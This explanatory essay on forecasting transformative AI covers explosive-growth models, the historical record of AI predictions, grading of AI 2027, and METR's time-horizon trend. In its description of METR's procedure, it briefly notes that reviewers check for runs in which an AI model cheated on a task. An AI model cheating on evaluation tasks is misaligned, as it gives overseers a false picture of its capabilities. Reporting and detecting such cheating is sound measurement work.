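Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026) still gives a median of 2047. Roodman contrasts this "outside view", based only on past changes in growth, with a reasonable "inside view", based on present circumstances. On the inside view, growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries have less catching up left to do.

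### Why growth stopped accelerating

To choose between the two records, we need to know why growth accelerated for so long and then stopped accelerating. Davidson's explanation starts with the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If a country doubles its factories and workers, it can double its output with the technology it already has. If it also improves its technology, output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so greater output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating.

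The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for the first half of this story. He compared five regions that had long been isolated from each other and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120. But a third factor could explain the match. For example, Eurasia had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could account for both its larger population and its later inventions.

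Most research on very long-run growth emphasises a single break around the industrial revolution rather than an accelerating trend. If that is right, there may be no such trend to resume, although there could still be another break. Davidson thinks the feedback between people and ideas probably played an important role, but not the only one.

If he is right, growth could accelerate again once machines can replace workers, because companies could use output to build more machines, as farmers once used it to feed more children. This argument doesn't show when such machines will exist. Roodman's median of 2043 doesn't either, since his curve mostly describes centuries in which population still responded to output.

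A very simple model shows how replacing workers could lead to explosive growth. Suppose machines do all the work, including building more machines:

output = A × K

K is the stock of machines and A is how much each produces in a year. Suppose a machine produces a third of its own cost each year, people invest a fifth of all output in new machines, and machines never wear out. The stock then grows by about 6.7% a year. If better technology makes each machine 4.5 times as productive, the stock grows by 30% a year. That improvement would take 76 years if productivity rose at an ordinary 2% a year, or less if machines also did research. In today's economy, by contrast, extra machines eventually sit idle because there is nobody to run them.

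Davidson puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then do so at more than a third. Multiplying these gives a probability of more than 10%. Replacing the first figure with the 20% chance of AGI by 2100 from his semi-informative priors lowers the result to about 7%. Growth models therefore don't account for most of the doubt or confidence in these estimates. Someone who gives explosive growth a 60% chance must assign a much higher probability than Davidson does to AI arriving, to its causing explosive growth, or to both.

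He also considers stagnation highly plausible. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while growth in income per person has only held steady. If population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will incomes. Constant growth at 2% is surprisingly hard to explain, because most models produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value. It therefore isn't a safe default forecast for the rest of the century.

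In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He points out that the survey didn't mention advanced AI or show the experts any data from before 1900. Their answers still count against explosive growth, though less than they would if the experts had considered AI and given the same answers.

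### The feedback equation

Economists often describe research with an equation from the work of Charles Jones:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the speed by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if researchers have already made the easy ones.

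Now suppose that AI does the research, and that research effort grows in proportion to A. We can replace L with A, leaving out a constant, and then divide both sides by A to get the growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, every improvement in technology raises the growth rate, so growth accelerates without limit. If the sum is 1, growth is constant, and if it is less than 1, growth slows. In the following illustration, technology starts growing by 10% a year.

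| λ + φ | Growth rate once technology is 1,000 times better | Years needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 149 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 69 |
| 1.2 | 40% | 37 |

In the last row, the equation reaches infinity after 50 years. Physical limits or something else the equation omits would interfere long before then, but the first 37 years could still be dramatic.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Research effort therefore has to double every 13 years, growing by more than 5% a year, just to keep technology improving at a steady rate. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, each 1% increase in effort improves technology by only about 0.28%. In the equation, this ratio equals λ / (1 − φ). If φ is below 1, the ratio has to be above 1 for λ + φ to be above 1, so research in the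 economy as a whole falls far short of that threshold.

This is a strong objection to the idea that clever machines must cause an explosion just because they can do research. It is weaker against Davidson's scenario, in which machines also produce everything else. Research effort then outpaces technology, because better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, and these do more research and produce more output. Davidson finds that with realistic numbers this loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The important assumption is that machines can replace people almost everywhere, including in the factories that build the machines.

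### How much a bottleneck limits growth

Suppose a laboratory spends 100 days testing a new material, 80 on calculation and planning and 20 waiting for samples to age. If AI does the calculation and planning ten times faster, the test takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI does that work instantly, the test still takes 20 days, so faster thinking alone can't speed up the process more than five times.

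The same reasoning applies to an economy in which some essential task is not automated. Davidson discusses a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays high only if people keep automating more tasks, and one essential task that they never automate would prevent explosive growth. That task needn't be technically difficult to automate, because people may prefer a human carer, for example.

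But a bottleneck that limits how far output can rise doesn't necessarily limit how fast it rises. A fivefold increase over six years is growth of about 31% a year, which is explosive while it lasts. The limit could also rise if the laboratory aged hundreds of samples at once, or used better calculations to choose the two worth testing.

Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, and admits that he has spent very little time on the question. He argues that removing bottlenecks would bring huge rewards, and that only one country would need to do so. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and some businesses already grow by 30%. These comparisons are only mildly encouraging, because China could adopt technology that other countries had already invented, and a fast-growing business can hire workers and buy materials from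 the rest of the economy, which the world economy as a whole can't do.

### The estimates and arguments of two skeptics

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) forecasts the productivity gain from AI over ten years by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI will affect by the average cost saving in the affected tasks. Acemoglu estimated that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and would save about 15% of the cost of each. The result is a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year.

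Suppose AI affects 40% of tasks and halves their cost, which is far more optimistic than he assumes. The gain is then 20% over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. This would be a remarkable decade, but nowhere near explosive growth. His conclusion therefore holds despite large errors in his inputs, provided his method is right for the purpose.

Acemoglu's method works well for modest savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new inventions that AI might bring about, because he thought AI was unlikely to transform science within ten years. It also has no feedback loop in which one year's savings produce better AI the next. His estimate is good evidence about how AI like that of 2024 would affect the economy as it spread. It is weak evidence against a forecast about AI that does research, because it assumes that no such AI will matter in those ten years.

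In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the hypothesis that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it is far more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim and argues that its supporters haven't given enough evidence for it. His reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, some parts of the process may not speed up, and hardware eventually reaches physical limits. He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in playing strength.

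The bottleneck and the difficulty of finding ideas are real objections, but whether they stop the process depends on numbers missing from Thorstad's general argument. The point about chess depends partly on the scale. Even if each extra 100 rating points takes twice as much computing power, we still don't know whether 100 points is a small or a large improvement. Similarly, in AI research, a system's score on some test may rise slowly while each extra point makes it much more useful to researchers.

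Thorstad's argument works best against Vinge and Good, who expected an intelligence explosion to follow more or less automatically. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires much less. A burst of self-improvement that ended after a few years might still produce systems able to do most scientific work.

### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

In September 2026, nine economists replaced the general argument with an estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Jones's equation to AI research itself. For them, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can train an equally capable system with half the computation. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. It would if

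a × b × c > 1

where a is the extra efficiency gained from extra research effort, b is the extra research effort gained from more capable AI, and c is the extra capability gained from greater efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This return is much higher than the 0.28 in the earlier example for the whole economy. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, and put c at about 6.5. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, b, the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index, has to be about 15%.

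To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues look at Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and that the true effect on research is even smaller because research also needs computers and experiments.

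This is evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining acceleration is already under way, but it is compatible with substantial acceleration. The three numbers multiply to about 0.56. In the same model, as long as the other inputs kept growing, a loop of that strength would eventually make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as they would without AI's help, though progress would still depend on people and money.

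The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If all of the gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was also twofold rather than fourfold, the recent figure would be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has probably been growing, and cite a report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

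In a note for the AI-testing organisation METR (2026), two of the economists call the estimate "very loose" and a first draft. They see several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a fast and prolonged acceleration.

One of those ways is a low limit on how much software can improve. If software uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Another is a shortage of computers for experiments, which would leave AI researchers with more ideas than they could test. Improvements to algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case AI can't go far by improving software alone. Computers may be hard to obtain for political reasons too. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

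Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. AI can practise endlessly on making programs run faster because the results are easy to check, whereas it is much harder to check whether a company has a good strategy. AI could therefore keep improving at mathematics, programming and making AI efficient while its effect on most jobs grew slowly. Anyone who infers 30% economic growth directly from faster AI research is assuming that progress in the narrower abilities carries over to the broader ones.

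A second paper from the same month, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), explains why speed alone is a poor guide to whether AI progress is self-amplifying. In its model, AI can improve rapidly without a self-amplifying loop, for instance because researchers are very productive for other reasons. A loop can also become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. If organisations share their improvements, the whole field can pass the threshold for self-amplification even though no single company has. Estimates based on one company's engineers could miss this.

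Forecasters can use all these models to see which assumptions matter, but not whether those assumptions are true. With one set of plausible numbers, AI research speeds up for a while and then returns to its old pace, and with a slightly different set it keeps accelerating. Better equations won't settle which numbers are right. Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish without much difficulty, such as how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public data on the share spent on running AI systems.

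## The record of past AI forecasts

Since growth models can't show which numbers are right, many people turn to the record of earlier forecasters. Karnofsky sometimes hears the argument that excited technologists have always said transformative AI was imminent and have always been wrong, so today's forecasters probably are too. To judge this argument, we need to know what those technologists predicted and what we can infer from their failure about anyone else's forecast.

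Much of the historical evidence comes from a review that Muehlhauser (2016) wrote for Open Philanthropy. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, tracked down the original sources of many predictions to read them in context, and considered how he would have reacted at the time. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known examples of that hype were.

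### The optimists of 1956 to 1973

Some of the predictions were bold. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for this, but he made narrower predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would become world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

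Many early AI researchers were optimistic because they thought a program that could play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect. They ignored the many brilliant chess players who were unexceptional at everything else. They also expected to find out within a few years how people think.

The most extreme quotation from the period is probably false. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is full of mistakes. Its writer called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot named Shakey could explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had actually believed an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him or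 his colleague John McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977.

Muehlhauser also thinks people misread Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This context softens his forecast about employment much more than his forecast about what machines could do, which was badly wrong. People could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him because her time is worth more in court.

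Researchers were also less united than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, about 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group was wrong, and by most definitions so was the second, whose 50 years ended in 2022. The third group's answer has held up so far. The vast majority of early AI publications didn't predict a date, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, which would mean that the forecasts people remember come mostly from the optimists.

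Government support for AI research fell around 1973. A report by the British mathematician James Lighthill led his government to stop funding it at all but two universities, and the American defence research agency DARPA reduced its funding too. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it in a state of "explosive growth". When he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, researchers were finding that the methods they had used in simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems.

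### Expert systems, radiologists and driverless cars

Investors returned to AI in the early 1980s to fund expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to one narrow job. One of the first, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, before enthusiasm and funding collapsed in an "AI winter".

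AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, when they were worried that the public expected too much. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had already attributed the problem to scarce funding, which he said left researchers "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, but he thinks people in this second wave, in the 1980s, were excited about useful commercial programs rather than human-level AI. Karnofsky therefore disputes the claim that technologists have repeatedly and wrongly predicted transformative AI. He sees one period of excessive expectations, from 1956 to 1973. The 1980s are still relevant to the other complaint about hype, that AI attracts too much money, because investors can lose large sums on a technology even if nobody promised them human-level AI.

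The best-known failures of the 2010s were narrow too. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because computers would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Both men underestimated how much harder it is to do the whole job, including the rare cases where a mistake could kill someone, than to do the central task well. Their errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts of rapid automation in medicine or transport, even from people who understand the technology.

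A proper sample of forecasts would be more useful than famous examples. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (That should leave 19 others, but Muehlhauser lists 29, which would make the total 75.) Contractors working with the research institute MIRI assembled the collection, and one of those futurists had co-founded MIRI. People searching in different circles might have found different forecasts.

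The collection contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, which fits the idea that experts became cautious after the first wave. But the collection is too unrepresentative to show how wrong AI forecasters usually are. Many old forecasts are also impossible to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that long-range forecasts in general were often too vague to judge. Minsky's "substantially solved" is a good example.

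### How much the failures prove

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967 without a computer chess champion. Someone could have concluded that computer chess was hype and kept believing it for thirty years, until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig correctly predicted the year in their 1995 textbook, by plotting the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extending the line. A reader who dismissed their forecast because people had been overhyping computer chess since the 1950s would have been wrong within two years.

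Premature forecasts are evidence against a technology only if they are more common for technologies that fail than for those that succeed. Suppose enthusiasts' forecasts were wrong by decades for 60% of the technologies that eventually succeeded and 80% of those that never did. A history of such forecasts would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Someone who had given transformative AI a 20% chance by some date should lower it to about 16%.

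The ratio would have to be about 0.08 to bring 20% down to 2%, which is possible only if at most 8% of successful technologies attracted premature forecasts. The true share is probably much higher, because people who want to build something difficult tend to be optimistic about it.

Adjusting for failed forecasts can also count the same evidence twice. Davidson's prior already includes every year since 1956 in which researchers failed to build AGI. Minsky's forecast failed because those years passed without success, so lowering Davidson's figure because Minsky was wrong mostly counts those years again. Minsky's error adds information only about how far to trust people who make forecasts like his.

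A forecaster's record can be very useful when the same person makes another forecast. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had moved 16 years later in only eight years, so a listener in 1970 had good reason to doubt the new one. But doubting a forecast doesn't justify believing the opposite. If someone announces every year that AGI is two years away, the latest announcement is not evidence either way, and we should return to the probability that the other evidence supports, without going below it.

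A bad record also counts against anyone who uses the same method. The founders of AI reasoned from success on a small problem to success on a large one. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this the "first-step fallacy" and explained why such reasoning kept failing. As a problem gets bigger, the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows explosively, so a method that works on a small version can require far too much computation on a large one. Someone who infers from an AI system's excellent test scores that it can soon run a company may be making the same mistake. Russell and Norvig instead extended a measured trend and predicted only the thing they had measured.

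Trend extrapolation can also fail, sometimes by underestimating progress. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the amount of computation needed to train it. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later assessment of her model. He says she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres but assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Her 30% figure came mainly from a study of progress on one easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Alexander thinks this error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to throw off the whole estimate.

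### The skeptics' record

Skeptics of AI have also made mistaken forecasts, which the argument from past hype leaves out. In one of the earliest critiques of AI, published in 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have any. He was wrong about translation. In 1966, an American advisory committee made the more limited claim that no machine could translate general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The committee was right, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation.

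In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had certain limits. Their mathematics was correct, but research funding for all kinds of neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. Today's language models are neural networks. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been more careful in 1961. He doubted that computers like those of his day could do pattern recognition or translation efficiently, and suggested that these tasks might need a different type of machine in which, as in a neural network, no single component had a simple function of its own.

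The most famous skeptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor because some histories describe Dreyfus as badly misinformed and because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading it, he judged that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers had answered Dreyfus, and those who did often misrepresented his arguments.

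Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus's report persuasive in 1965, but he can't be sure because he read it knowing how the next fifty years had turned out. At the time, he might have assumed that the experts had found a technical error in it, or he might not have read it at all. Dreyfus was also easy to misread because he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day.

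In these cases, skeptics were much more accurate when predicting that particular methods would fail than when predicting that no method could succeed. There are only a few cases, and historians tend to remember the critics who turned out to be right. Still, the cases suggest that a good argument against today's language models would be a reason to expect delay, but only a weak reason to think transformative AI will never come.

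In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews writes that he once thought acquaintances who bet their careers on AI mattering enormously had made a bad bet. He now says it turned out better than he could have imagined. However, his examples are people who became prominent, such as a co-founder of Anthropic, and someone who made a similar bet on AI in 1985 would have had a different experience.

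### Forecasts that have recently come due

Since about 2016, forecasters have made many predictions about AI precise enough to check, and they have both underestimated and overestimated the speed of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts of particular achievements with what happened. Forecasters expected AI to write code for simple sorting algorithms in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but no machine could when the article appeared. Their forecasts for answering simple factual questions were off by only a year.

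AI forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, show no clear bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

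Even a precise forecast can be hard to grade fairly. Suppose a panel of experts expects AI to score 14% on a set of programming problems, and AI scores 33%. Their forecast may still have been roughly right if the 33% came from an easier set of problems than the one they had in mind.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the following year and later grades them itself. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This record is hard to judge because a forecaster can score 100% by predicting only what everyone expects.

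*AI 2027* is a more demanding test because it predicts a sequence of events. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had written a similar story in 2021 about the years up to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right, and that a detailed story is bound to get many things wrong.

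The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the pace of each measurable quantity with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. It estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the runaway progress that the scenario places in 2027 would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
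| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

On the bug-fixing test, AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain, yet revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Forecasters in a separate AI Digest survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, made errors in the same directions. They were too optimistic about the bug-fixing test, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%, and much too cautious about the revenue of the leading AI companies, which they underestimated by about half.

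The 65% also depends on how AI Futures Project combined the results. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but the group preferred an average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Its choice of the method that gave the lower figure is mildly reassuring, since it was grading its own predictions. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against a central path from the group's forecasting model, and at 66% against the graph it had originally published, which contained an error.

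*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes new ways of forecasting when AI will automate coding and regrades the scenario. It puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo uses 75%. The increase doesn't simply mean that progress sped up, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including its poor predictions of mid-2025 test scores. The update also lists clear misses. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects, but it doesn't seem to have done so in reality, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had hardly changed.

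Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 did much worse than this. But the grades so far cover only the opening of the scenario, in which AI gradually becomes more useful to programmers. The much more contentious part, in which automated research produces superintelligence within a year, can't be graded yet. Other forecasts of imminent AGI have the same problem. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It leaves the other four undecided.

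The most recent check compares only one quantity with the scenario, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. In both earlier gradings, this had been well behind schedule. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that it was five months ahead. They relied on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR said that it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the bottom of that range most of the five-month lead would probably disappear. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

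In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that people should now expect faster progress, but worries that some are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also thinks many of them are belatedly correcting a mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace of development for months.

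## Measured trends in what AI systems can do

Forecasts like *AI 2027* rely heavily on extending charts of AI's abilities into the future. This assumes that whatever raised the measured quantity will keep raising it at the same rate, and that the quantity tracks what the forecast is about. The second assumption is easy to meet for world population, which people can count directly, but nobody can directly measure how close AI is to transforming the world.

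In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky imagined a chart on which AI's impressiveness rises each year towards a line marked "transformative AI". He couldn't find a scale for the vertical axis that experts wouldn't fiercely dispute. Computers were superhuman at chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats in photographs, and he often heard one researcher call a new result huge while another called it minor. He suggested that AI might first master anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten, but he thought even this might be hard to extrapolate.

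### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has since built a scale much like that one. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

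1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the rest.
3. It runs each AI model six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
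4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

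The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would often need much less time.

### From three and a half minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that update. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

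| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
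| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction but the rows above it don't, so the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably a little larger than the table suggests. METR added Mythos in May and warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

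From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. METR's own fitted trends show it doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between these rates when she made her forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected progress had sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so a single doubling in the remaining ten months would be enough to reach her forecast. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12 hours literally.

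### How long until a month of work

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings. The table below counts forward from Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 17-fold | 11 months | January 2027 |
| Four months | 8-fold | 15 months | May 2027 |
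| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 2 years | Early 2028 |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month rate for METR's chart.

The choice of period therefore moves the date by more than a year. The long trend is steadier because it has more data points, but it includes early models such as GPT-2, which companies built quite differently from current ones. The short trend describes current methods better, but it covers few models and may include a temporary boost. Companies have recently gained a lot from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever worked. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this can quickly increase the amount tenfold, but once it uses half, it can't do that again without buying far more computers. Someone who thinks this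 boost is nearly over should use a slower rate.

The starting point is just as uncertain. Assuming the horizon doubles every four months, month-long tasks would be 20 months away if Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5.3 hours, but five months away if it is 66 hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart covers a narrower range of tasks than the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure capability. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year and has since stayed roughly steady. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using its own version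 of the index, estimates 16.4 since August 2025.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two measures. Among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which is close to METR's trend since 2023 of 131 days. A doubling every 89 days would need about 20 points a year, faster than either Epoch or OpenAI reports. This favours the middle of the range only modestly, because the rule of thumb is based on the same models as METR's trend.

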